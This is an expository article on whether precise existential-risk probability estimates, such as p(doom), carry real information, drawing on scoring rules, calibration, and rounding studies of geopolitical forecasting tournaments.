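# Whether Precise Existential Risk Estimates Carry Real Information

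## What is an existential risk estimate, and what would it mean for its digits to be informative?

An existential risk estimate is a stated probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects, usually by a given date. People have made such estimates for nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence. An estimate for AI is informally called p(doom), and often has no fixed definition or date. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected estimates from subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

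Many people give their estimates to the nearest percent and later revise them. Suppose a researcher says in January that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 12%, and in June says 14%. The increase may reflect something the researcher learned in between. Or the researcher may hold the same view and simply have given a slightly different number, much as someone guessing the length of a room might say five metres one day and five and a half the next. Even if the researcher's view did change, the difference may not matter, because everyone who acts on the estimate would do the same thing at 12% and at 14%.

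### Probabilities for events that happen once

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* responds to the old worry that numbers like these mean nothing. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, and anyone can check by drawing. Nobody can check a 45% chance that people land on Mars before 2050 in this way, and a person who said 45.11782% would sound unhinged. Alexander argues that the number sums up how the arguments balance, on a finer scale than "unlikely" and "very unlikely" allow. It does not measure how much the speaker knows, since 50% is right both for a fair coin and for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction.

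Philosophers call this kind of number a subjective probability. It runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how strongly a person expects something, whether or not there are frequencies to support it. Philosophers make the idea exact in two main ways, using bets or scores.

The betting account goes back to Bruno de Finetti. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains, your probability for an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the researcher gives 14% to extinction by 2100 and 90% to survival. The researcher would then pay 14 cents for a one-dollar bet on extinction and 90 cents for a one-dollar bet on survival. Exactly one of the bets would win, so the researcher would lose 4 cents whatever happened. Your probabilities expose you to a sure loss of this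 sort if and only if they break the rules of the probability calculus. Probabilities that obey the rules are called "coherent".

It is hard to use bets to measure how likely someone thinks the end of the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* explain that the price of a bet measures the chance that the event happens *and* somebody pays the prize. After extinction nobody would pay, so a bettor who cares only about the money should offer nothing for the bet, however likely they think extinction is. One can instead ask what price the person would regard as fair without placing the bet, but the answer is then just another statement by that person.

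The scoring account needs no payout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a version in which each probability receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. If humanity goes extinct, the careless pair of 14% for extinction and 90% for survival has a total penalty of 1.5496, while a coherent pair of 12% and 88% has 1.5488. If humanity survives, the penalties are 0.0296 and 0.0288, so the coherent pair has the lower penalty in either case. De Finetti and others proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty in all possible worlds, and that no set has a lower penalty than a coherent one in all possible worlds.

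So it makes sense to give a probability to a single event, but neither account determines which number to give. A researcher can coherently put the chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe at 12% and 88%, 14% and 86%, or 90% and 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of the practice, accept that one can in principle give probabilities to unique events. But they object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the AI figures rest neither on a class of similar past events nor on a theory from which they could be deduced, and describe them as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Both they and Alexander would let the researcher say 14%, but they disagree about what that number is based on.

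### How forecasters earn a score

Most forecasts can be tested against outcomes. A question reaches *resolution* when its answer becomes known, and once enough questions have resolved, we can compare the probabilities with what happened.

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events to which a forecaster gives 10% happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, has an invented example in which rain falls on 105 days of the year. Someone who said "29%" every morning would be calibrated but would not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This person lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The forecaster in the guide's example predicts rain on 120 days, of which 82 are wet,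 and dry weather on 245, of which 23 are wet. Giving a 68% chance of rain on the first group of days and 9% on the second would also be calibrated, and it would separate the days when rain is likely from those when it is not.

(Meteorologists call this sorting of cases "resolution", which has nothing to do with a question resolving. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) uses the word in that sense when it describes accuracy as a lack of systematic mistakes combined with high information content.)

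The *Brier score*, which rewards both virtues, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 14% scores 0.14² = 0.0196 if the event does not happen and 0.86² = 0.7396 if it does. Over the rainy year, the person who always says 29% averages 0.205, and the one who says 68% or 9% averages 0.128.

The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. They score almost the same if the event happens (−0.01 and −0.001), but differ much more if it does not (−4.6 and −6.9). A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and in practice Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

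Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Simpler rules can lack this property. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a fair die will land on six, and their score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who honestly reported 17% would score 0.72 on average, while one who reported 5% would score 0.80, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

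The *log odds* of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p). Equal steps on this scale represent equal strengths of evidence, and a step of one *bit* doubles the odds. Going from 12% to 14% multiplies the odds by 1.19, or about a quarter of a bit. To justify that change, the researcher needs to have seen evidence about 1.19 times as likely to appear if extinction is coming as if it is not. The same two-point increase requires much more evidence near zero, since going from 1% to 3% triples the odds, which takes 1.6 bits.

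### What a digit can be informative about

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps somebody decide). A single digit of a risk estimate can likewise be informative about the forecaster, the world or the right decision.

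A digit carries information about the world if rounding it away makes the expected score worse. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is p(1−p) + (p−q)². The first term is uncertainty that no report can remove, so rounding affects only the second. If 14% is correct, rounding it to 10% raises the expected score by 0.0016. That difference is small, and it arises only if the 4 in 14 reflected evidence about the event. If the forecaster picked that digit at random, rounding does no harm on average and may even help. Detecting such differences takes many resolved questions, but Alexander cites studies in which the second digit of superforecasters' estimates did add information.

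We can learn about the speaker by asking the same person again, after long enough for them to forget their old answer and with no relevant news in between, and seeing if they give the same digit. Some laboratory evidence is encouraging. The subjects in *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* (1993) gave reliable probabilities under all three assessment methods that the experimenters tried. But their figures also drifted down slightly over the course of the experiment, which the experimenters linked to falling overconfidence. A person's number can therefore move systematically through practice alone, without any news about the event, which is a reason for caution about the 12% and the 14%. "Reliable" is also a looser standard than "the same to the nearest percent". The test is imperfect too, since someone who always says 14% because they once said it in an interview will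 pass.

A digit passes the decision test if some choice depends on it. Suppose a precaution costs 13 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is 14% but not if it is 12%, so the second digit matters to this buyer. If the precaution costs 2, it is worth buying at either probability, and the second digit doesn't affect the decision.

A digit can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The WMO guide's example of accuracy without value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The guide also discusses fog at airports, where a missed warning is so serious that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting fog too often. Those warnings are useful to the airport even though they don't accurately report what the forecasters believe. Someone who quotes a high p(doom) to get people to act may be doing something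 similar, in which case a listener who takes the figure as a sincere belief will misread it.

The answer may also depend on which part of the number we mean. 1% and 10% differ in order of magnitude, 10% and 20% in the first digit, and 12% and 14% in the second digit. For each pair, the table gives the distance in bits and the expected loss in logarithmic score from reporting the lower figure when the higher one is correct.

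| Estimates | What differs | Distance in bits | Expected loss in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | order of magnitude | 3.5 | 0.144 |
| 10% and 20% | first digit | 1.2 | 0.044 |
| 12% and 14% | second digit | 0.26 | 0.0018 |

By this measure, the penalty for getting the order of magnitude wrong is about eighty times the penalty for getting the second digit wrong. A researcher might have good grounds for "more like 10% than 1%" but none for preferring 14% to 12%. The same researcher might still repeat 14% for years, and the second digit would then carry information about the researcher but not about the risk.

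### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

All of this scoring requires known outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in passing that extinction forecasts are "of course impossible to evaluate", though such a forecast can be scored if humanity survives the period it covers.

If humanity goes extinct, the question has an answer and nobody is left to record it. (An existential catastrophe short of extinction would leave survivors, but they would have to wait a very long time to be sure that the loss was permanent.)

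If humanity survives to the date in question, the survivors can score every forecaster. One who said 1% gets ln 0.99 = −0.010, and one who said 10% gets ln 0.90 = −0.105. The gap is about 0.095, which means survival was only 1.1 times as likely on the first forecaster's view as on the second's. Someone who started out trusting the two equally would, by 2100, give the 1% forecaster 52% of the weight and the other 48%. For forecasters who said 12% and 14%, the gap is 0.023, and the weights would move from even to 50.6% and 49.4%. Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative even in ordinary cases, where the remedy is to add more questions. On a hundred similar questions where the event happens a tenth of the time, a forecaster who always said 1% would fall about 14 points behind one who always said 10%, but no such set of questions exists for extinction.

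Splitting the question up by year does not help either. A forecaster who gives 10% to extinction by 2100 can turn that into a probability for each year, given survival so far, and be scored every December. But the yearly chances of survival multiply to 0.90, so if humanity survives, the yearly log scores add up to ln 0.90, the same as the score on the single question.

Existential risk forecasts can be scored only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts because it counts both outcomes. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a logarithmic score of p·ln q + (1−p)·ln(1−q), which is highest at q = p. If nobody is around to apply the penalty after a catastrophe, the first term drops out. The remaining term is highest at q = 0, whatever the forecaster believes.

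*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a half-joking comment that recommends giving the lowest possible probability on Metaculus's main extinction question, since forecasters earn points only if humanity survives. The writer who quotes it thinks that some users take the advice seriously. One such question on Metaculus, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, opened in 2017 and resolves on 2 January 2100. In October 2025 it had about 1,800 forecasters and a combined forecast of 1%. It is hard to tell how much of that 1% reflects what forecasters believe and how much is a sensible response to the scoring.

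*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities by arguing that they let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. That is true for questions that resolve. A forecaster's record on those questions may or may not indicate how accurate the same person's 14% for extinction is, and no one will ever be able to find out by scoring the extinction forecast.

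## How much precision holds up in forecasts that can be checked?

Unlike extinction forecasts, hundreds of thousands of forecasts about elections, wars and treaties can now be checked against what happened. Researchers have rounded these forecasts and scored them again to see whether the scores get worse. They call the accuracy lost to rounding the *returns to precision*.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of this kind. It responds to a long-running argument in the US intelligence agencies, where analysts usually give probabilities in words. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction, since both rest on gut feeling. If he is right, a few broad categories should be as informative as percentages.

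### The forecasts

The data come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments and supplied the questions. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues kept the yes-or-no questions and the people who made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. Some forecasters worked alone and others in teams, and a random subset took an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year the project named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

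When left to choose, most people used round numbers. Multiples of ten made up 49% of the forecasts, and other multiples of five another 25%. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counted how many different values each person used in a year. The average was 22 in the second year and 30 in the third and fourth, compared with the 21 values on a scale in steps of five. Superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points, according to earlier work on the project quoted in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025).

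About three quarters of the forecasts are already multiples of five, so rounding to the nearest five points leaves them unchanged. Only the remaining quarter can be used to test whether single-point differences carry information.

### What rounding cost

Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They chose the bins to match how intelligence analysts express likelihood. Phrases such as "we judge" imply only that something is likely, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and a scale of terms from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven. The official 2015 version of that scale has unequal bins, with "even chance" covering 45% to 55% and "almost certain" only 95% to 99%.

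They then compared Brier scores before and after rounding. The 888,328 forecasts are not independent evidence, because all the forecasts on one question share an outcome. The researchers therefore averaged the scores on each question for each group of forecasters and compared these averages question by question. The table shows how much worse the scores became after rounding, with the mean across questions first and the median second.

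| Group | Mean Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven official terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 31.4% / 22.1% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 15.0% / 9.9% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 48.6% / 30.1% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% / 141.7% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 40.4% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 1.7% |

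Rounding reduced accuracy in every group, most of all among the best forecasters. Lowenthal's doubt about distinguishing 6-in-10 from 7-in-10 therefore looks too strong, at least if it means that people can't make any distinctions finer than "likely" and "unlikely".

The 236% and 562% figures for superforecasters need careful interpretation because they mostly reflect rounding a well-founded "almost certainly not" to "one in six" or "one in four". Someone who says 1% about an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001. With three bins, the 1% becomes 16.7% and the score becomes 0.0278, which is 278 times as large. Superforecasters were often both confident and right, and their median score on a question was only 0.032, so a small absolute change in score is a large percentage change.

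With seven bins, the losses for ordinary forecasters are small. The mean loss of 1.9% for the whole pool is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss of 1.2% is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) reported in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a draft with fewer forecasts, that rounding to the official terms worsened the scores on 72% of questions.

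### Forecasts near zero

The XPT's median extinction estimates, 6% and 1%, both fall into the lowest of seven equal bins, so rounding would turn both into 7.1%. The results at the low end of the scale therefore matter more for existential risk than those in the middle.

Superforecasters benefited most from precision when forecasting low probabilities. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts between 0% and 14% to the midpoint of that range worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by 85.8% on average and by 32.2% on the median question. For forecasts between 43% and 56%, rounding to the midpoint worsened scores by only 1.8% and 1.0%.

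The pool as a whole did much worse. Rounding its lowest forecasts made its Brier scores 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better on the median question. Rounding improved its logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes more heavily, by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median.

Discarding digits can improve forecasts when the forecaster is overconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of a hundred events and six of them happen. Replacing each 2% with 7.1% brings the forecasts closer to the actual frequency of 6% and improves the average Brier score by about 0.0015. Readers would do better to use 7.1%, even though 2% tells them more about what the forecaster believed.

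Jeffrey Friedman gave a more optimistic account to the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, for its article *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*. He said that forecasters gained the most from precision at very small probabilities and could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. The published figures support this for superforecasters but are mixed at best for everyone else. The 2015 draft had already found that narrow bins at both ends of the scale improved many estimates by guarding against overconfidence. Forecasts below 1% are even harder to check because so few of the events happen.

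An estimate of 2% should be read as 2% when it comes from someone with a long record of accurate forecasts at probabilities near zero. Most people who publish existential risk estimates have no such record, so a 2% from them may be more like a vague "unlikely".

### How many distinctions people can make

Friedman and colleagues also tried to count the distinctions that forecasters could reliably make. They rounded forecasts into two bins, then three, then four, and so on, until rounding no longer caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. On 375 questions with enough data, they found that this took an average of 6.1 bins, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The number was above seven for 42% of the questions.

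They repeated the exercise for individual forecasters. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins (standard deviation 5.6), each about nine percentage points wide. A regression gives an estimate of 3.6 bins for a man of average age and accuracy who was never a superforecaster.

In the same regressions, accuracy was the strongest predictor of who could make finer distinctions. An improvement of one standard deviation in a person's Brier score was associated with about 1.6 more bins. People who answered more questions also had more bins, as did those with the hour of training (about 0.7 more) and those in teams (about 0.4 more). Education, numeracy and reasoning test scores predicted almost nothing once accuracy was taken into account.

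The researchers had expected that forecasters who often used numbers other than multiples of ten, such as 14% rather than 10%, would lose more accuracy from rounding. They found no significant relationship after allowing for forecasters' overall accuracy and experience, and the estimate leaned slightly the other way. A habit of giving exact numbers is therefore poor evidence that a person can judge probabilities that precisely.

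Friedman and colleagues point out that a person who makes more forecasts gives the test more statistical power, so smaller losses become significant. The 11.3 therefore does not measure how finely superforecasters can distinguish probabilities, and part of the difference between 3.6 and 11.3 may come from the number of forecasts each person made.

The choice of test can also mislead near zero. To decide whether rounding did harm, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in score by size and so gives a few very large changes little weight. They describe the comparison of medians as conservative, and in the middle of the scale it probably is. The problem near zero shows up with the earlier forecaster who says 2% about a hundred events, of which six happen. With eleven bins, the 2% becomes 4.5%. The average Brier score improves by 0.0014, because the gains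 on the six events outweigh the losses on the other 94. Yet those 94 individual scores each get slightly worse, so by the signed-rank test the evidence that rounding did harm would look overwhelming. An overconfident forecaster can thus appear to make finer distinctions than they really do. Rounding also worsened superforecasters' average score, so their skill near zero is real, but the count of 11.3 bins may be too high.

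The figure of 6.1 bins per question is harder to interpret, because each question has only one outcome. If the event doesn't happen, rounding hurts exactly those forecasters whose estimates were below the midpoint of their bin, whether they had good reasons or were lucky.

### When the loss is too small to see

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues rounded forecasts to the nearest 0.05, 0.10 or 0.33. They reported no significant loss of accuracy for any group at 0.05. Rounding to the nearest 0.10 made superforecasters' Brier scores significantly worse, while the accuracy of two comparison groups of other forecasters fell only with rounding to the nearest 0.33.

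This is the sort of evidence behind Scott Alexander's remark that the second digit of superforecasters' estimates adds information. It partly supports him, because it shows that rounding 14% to 10% lost information, but it doesn't show that rounding 14% to 15% did.

Superforecasters' estimates may carry information at a finer scale than ten points. Each person probably doesn't have a fixed number of probability levels they can tell apart, with better forecasters having more. Instead, every estimate probably has some error, which shrinks gradually with skill. An estimate with error can still carry information in its last digit. If a bathroom scale is off by a kilogram or two at random, people who weigh 71 on it are still slightly heavier on average than people who weigh 70. Similarly, someone torn between 10% and 15% may say 12% as a compromise, and rounding would lose that information.

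Superforecasters would not notice from their feedback if their in-between values were only noise. A random error of up to 2.5 percentage points in either direction adds about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, or 0.2% of their mean of 0.093. That such careful people still use these values is therefore only weak evidence that the values mean something.

How many questions would it take to detect the value of a digit? Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts lie evenly across bins of width w. Averaged over the bin, the expected loss of (p−q)² from rounding a true probability p to q is

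w²/12.

With ten-point bins the loss is 0.00083. With one-point bins it is 0.0000083.

Rounding changes the score on any single question by much more than the expected loss, and the change can go either way. For example, when a forecast of 14% is rounded to 15%, the score gets worse by 0.0029 if the event doesn't happen. If the event does happen, the score improves by 0.0171, which offsets the losses from about six questions where it doesn't. The expected loss is only 0.0001, which is hard to detect among changes this large.

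In general, the change in score is (q−p)² + 2(q−p)(p−o), where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The second part averages zero, but it has a variance of 4(q−p)²p(1−p). If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p(1−p) averages 1/6 and the variance comes to about w²/18. With n independent questions, the average loss is therefore z standard errors above zero when

n ≈ 8z²/w².

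For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z is 1.645. The table applies the formula to several widths and gives each loss as a share of the forecaster's average Brier score of 1/6.

| Width of bins | Expected loss in Brier score | Share of average score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 points (three bins) | 0.0093 | 5.6% | 200 |
| 14 points (seven bins) | 0.0017 | 1.0% | 1,100 |
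| 10 points | 0.00083 | 0.5% | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 0.00021 | 0.12% | 8,700 |
| 1 point | 0.0000083 | 0.005% | 220,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because with 2,200 questions the forecaster would have only about an even chance of a significant result, and would need about 4,900 for an 80% chance. The losses look realistic, since untrained individuals in the tournament lost 5.9% with three bins and 0.5% with seven.

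The Good Judgment Project had 380 questions, which by this formula is enough to detect the loss from rounding into bins about 24 points wide, or four bins in all. The real data made detection easier than the formula implies, because many forecasts were close to 0% or 100%, where outcomes vary less and rounding to a midpoint loses more accuracy. Adding forecasters gives only limited help, because they all share the same outcomes. Even if forecasts were informative to the single percentage point, a rounding test with 380 questions would almost certainly have missed it.

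A more direct test would compare how often events happen when a forecaster gives them a 12% chance and when the same forecaster gives them 14%. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the test would need about 1,500 questions at each value to have a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

Small samples are not the only problem. Even with unlimited data, rounding can cost nothing although the digit is informative. Suppose that a forecaster is right on average within each bin but exaggerates the differences inside it. When two forecasts in the same bin differ by two points, the true frequencies differ by only a fraction b of that. Rounding to the midpoint then costs

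(2b−1)·w²/12.

If b is 1, the digits are fully informative and rounding worsens the score by w²/12. If b is 0, the forecaster is picking them at random and rounding improves the score by the same amount. At b = 1/2 the two effects cancel out, so a rounding test would show no loss, even though events forecast at 14% still happen more often than events forecast at 12%, by one percentage point instead of two. A reader who knew that b was 1/2 could beat both the original and the rounded forecasts by moving each number halfway towards the midpoint.

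If rounding forecasts makes their average score significantly worse, that is good evidence that the lost digits carried information. Finding no significant loss is much weaker evidence that they carried none.

### Adding noise instead of rounding

Bins of equal width also have the drawback of treating a step from 1% to 6% (2.7 bits) like one from 45% to 50% (0.29 bits). Rounding can also improve a score by luck. If a forecast of 75% is rounded to 77% and the event occurs, the score improves, so results from small samples fluctuate as the bins get wider.

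Some forecasters have therefore proposed adding noise to the forecasts instead. They convert each probability to log odds, add a random amount, convert it back and take the logarithmic score. They repeat this many times, average the scores, and then start again with more noise. They measure precision as the amount of noise, in bits, at which the average score becomes noticeably worse. A smaller number means finer precision, because less noise is enough to worsen the score.

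Enthusiasts have tried this method on several large collections of forecasts. They found that prediction markets were more precise than surveys, Metaculus was more precise still, and PredictionBook, a website where people record their own predictions, was close to Metaculus. The method is slow, gives erratic results for small collections, and requires someone to decide how large a fall in the score is "noticeable".

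It also has a deeper flaw, because noise that averages zero in log odds lowers the average logarithmic score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. For example, moving an 80% forecast one bit up or down at random makes it 89% or 67%. The average score falls by 0.0385 either way, from −0.2231 to −0.2616 if the event happens and from −1.6094 to −1.6479 if it doesn't. The falls are equal because the scores for "yes" and "no" always differ by exactly the log odds, which the noise leaves unchanged on average.

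A forecaster with excellent information and one who invented every digit would see the same drop in score if they gave the same numbers. How steeply the score drops depends on how close the forecasts are to 50%, and the outcomes can affect the result only if they are used to decide what counts as a noticeable drop. The rankings of Metaculus and PredictionBook do not show that the digits on either site were informative.

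With the Brier score, the effect of noise does depend on the outcome. The same noise makes the 80% forecast's score worse by 0.022 if the event happens and better by 0.023 if it doesn't. A researcher again has to detect a small average loss among large changes in both directions, which takes thousands of questions.

### How far the results extend

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The Good Judgment Project did not randomly assign forecasters to answer in percentages or in words, so the study compares numbers with rounded numbers rather than with what analysts would have written. Friedman and colleagues doubt that a randomised comparison could work, because nobody can score "high confidence" without knowing whether the analyst meant 70% or 90%. The forecasters were also volunteers, and they predicted only future events, whereas intelligence analysts often have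 to judge present ones, such as whether a country is secretly building a bomb.

The most important limit on applying these results to existential risk is the time horizon. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days, while a forecast made today about 2100 looks about 350 times as far ahead as that average. To check whether easy, short-range forecasts explained their results, the researchers set aside 109,240 forecasts that were both very confident and made less than two weeks before the closing date, then split the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. Rounding reduced accuracy by similar amounts in all three. This suggests that precision holds up in forecasts several months ahead, but the researchers say they can't draw conclusions from their data about horizons of several years.

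Friedman and colleagues suggest that their findings may also apply to medicine, law and climate science. Foreign policy has few agreed theories and few large sets of comparable cases, so if precision improves accuracy there, it should also do so in fields that have more of both. By the same reasoning, precision is less likely to help in forecasts of extinction, which has even fewer comparable cases than foreign policy.

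Existential risk forecasters also lack the practice that the tournament provided. The participants who could make fine distinctions were those who were accurate or had answered many questions, and they had seen many of their own forecasts resolve. Someone who has spent years thinking about extinction may know far more about the subject than any volunteer in the tournament, but has never had the chance to learn whether their 14% should have been 12%.

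## Can accuracy at very small probabilities be tested?

Many existential risk estimates are at or below 1%, a range where the rounding tests had few events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this problem has no practical solution. A forecaster might do well on everyday questions while assigning 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million, and in their view no realistic track record would reveal the mistake. They support this with a thought experiment whose result depends heavily on whether the forecasters answer the same questions.

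### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Forecasters F and G answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, so if an event has a 0.2% chance, F says 0.2% and G says 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

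The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny. Call G's lowest forecast e, which here is 0.01. Only a fraction e of the questions have true probabilities below e, and even on those F expects to do only slightly better. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is of the order of e² in logarithmic score and e³ in Brier score. Luck, meanwhile, gives each forecaster's score on a single question a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. The number of questions needed therefore grows as 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score. (These are orders of magnitude. Working out the constants gives about two billion and two trillion.)

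In this experiment, however, F and G answer different questions, and most of the luck comes from which questions each of them gets and how those turn out. In a real tournament everyone usually answers the same questions, so a surprising outcome hurts nearly everyone at once. The chance variations in contestants' scores are then highly correlated, as Aldous (2021) points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the variance of the difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores over N shared questions. This variance is the sum of 4p(1−p)(q−q′)² over the questions, divided by N², where p is the true probability and q and q′ are the two forecasts. If F and G both say 37% on a question, they get the same score whatever happens, so that question adds no noise to the comparison.

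Suppose, then, that F and G answer the same questions. Only events with a true probability p below e matter. If such an event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about e − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(e/p). Averaged over all questions, F gains about e²/2 from events that don't happen and loses about e²/4 from those that do:

mean gap ≈ e²/2 − e²/4 = e²/4.

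The standard deviation of the gap on a single question is about e/2, almost all of it due to the few rare events that happen. F has a 95% chance of winning when the expected lead is 1.645 standard errors, which requires

N ≈ (1.645 × 2/e)² ≈ 10.8/e².

If e is 1%, that is about 108,000 questions. For the Brier score, the mean gap is about e³/3 and the standard deviation is about e²/√3, so N is about 8.1/e², or 81,000 questions for the same e.

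| Score | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 108,000 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 81,000 |

The Brier score needs slightly fewer questions because F's losses on the rare events that happen vary less in size.

F and G give the same answer on about 107,000 of the 108,000 questions. The other 1,080 or so have true probabilities below 1%, with an average of 0.5%, so about five of these events happen. F gains roughly 5.4 points in total from the events that don't happen and loses about half a point on each one that does, so its expected lead is about 2.7 points. If eleven events happened instead of five, that lead would disappear.

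These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when so few events decide the result. A more exact calculation gives F about a 93% chance of winning on logarithmic score with 108,000 questions, and F needs nearly 140,000 for a 95% chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. A little over a thousand questions about the right kind of event would almost be enough to distinguish F from G, and larger errors are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and the second is right. Almost certainly, none of the events will happen. If the first forecaster were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that result. When none happens, the first forecaster's logarithmic score is three points worse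 than the second's.

Smaller probabilities take much more data to test. Ruling out a probability p in this way requires about 3/p independent cases in which the event could have happened but didn't. That means 300 cases for a probability of 1% and 300,000 for one in 100,000. There are not even 300 such cases for human extinction.

### What can spoil the test

The contest above assumes that every question is resolved correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a few mistaken resolutions can make a minimum forecast like G's score better than the true probability, and it cites error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If 1% of answers are wrong at random, an event with a 0.1% chance will be recorded as having happened about 1.1% of the time. G's 1% then predicts the records better than F's 0.1%. In the contest, an error rate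 of about 0.25% would cancel F's whole advantage in logarithmic score.

Mixing rare events with ordinary questions causes another problem. An example in the same paper has fifty questions about events with a 50% chance and fifty about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who perfectly predicts the outcome of every rare question but says 50% to all the others has an average Brier score of 0.125. Someone who has no insight into the rare events, but improves their score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better average of about 0.10. This supports a narrower version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a forecaster's overall record may be very weak evidence of their skill with small probabilities.

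Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend logarithmic scores for existential risk tournaments partly because they are more sensitive than Brier scores to accuracy at low probabilities. Logarithmic scores can penalize false certainty very heavily. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, the second scores 9.2 points lower, using natural logarithms. To make up that difference with the same pair of forecasts, the second forecaster would need more than 900 other events not to happen.

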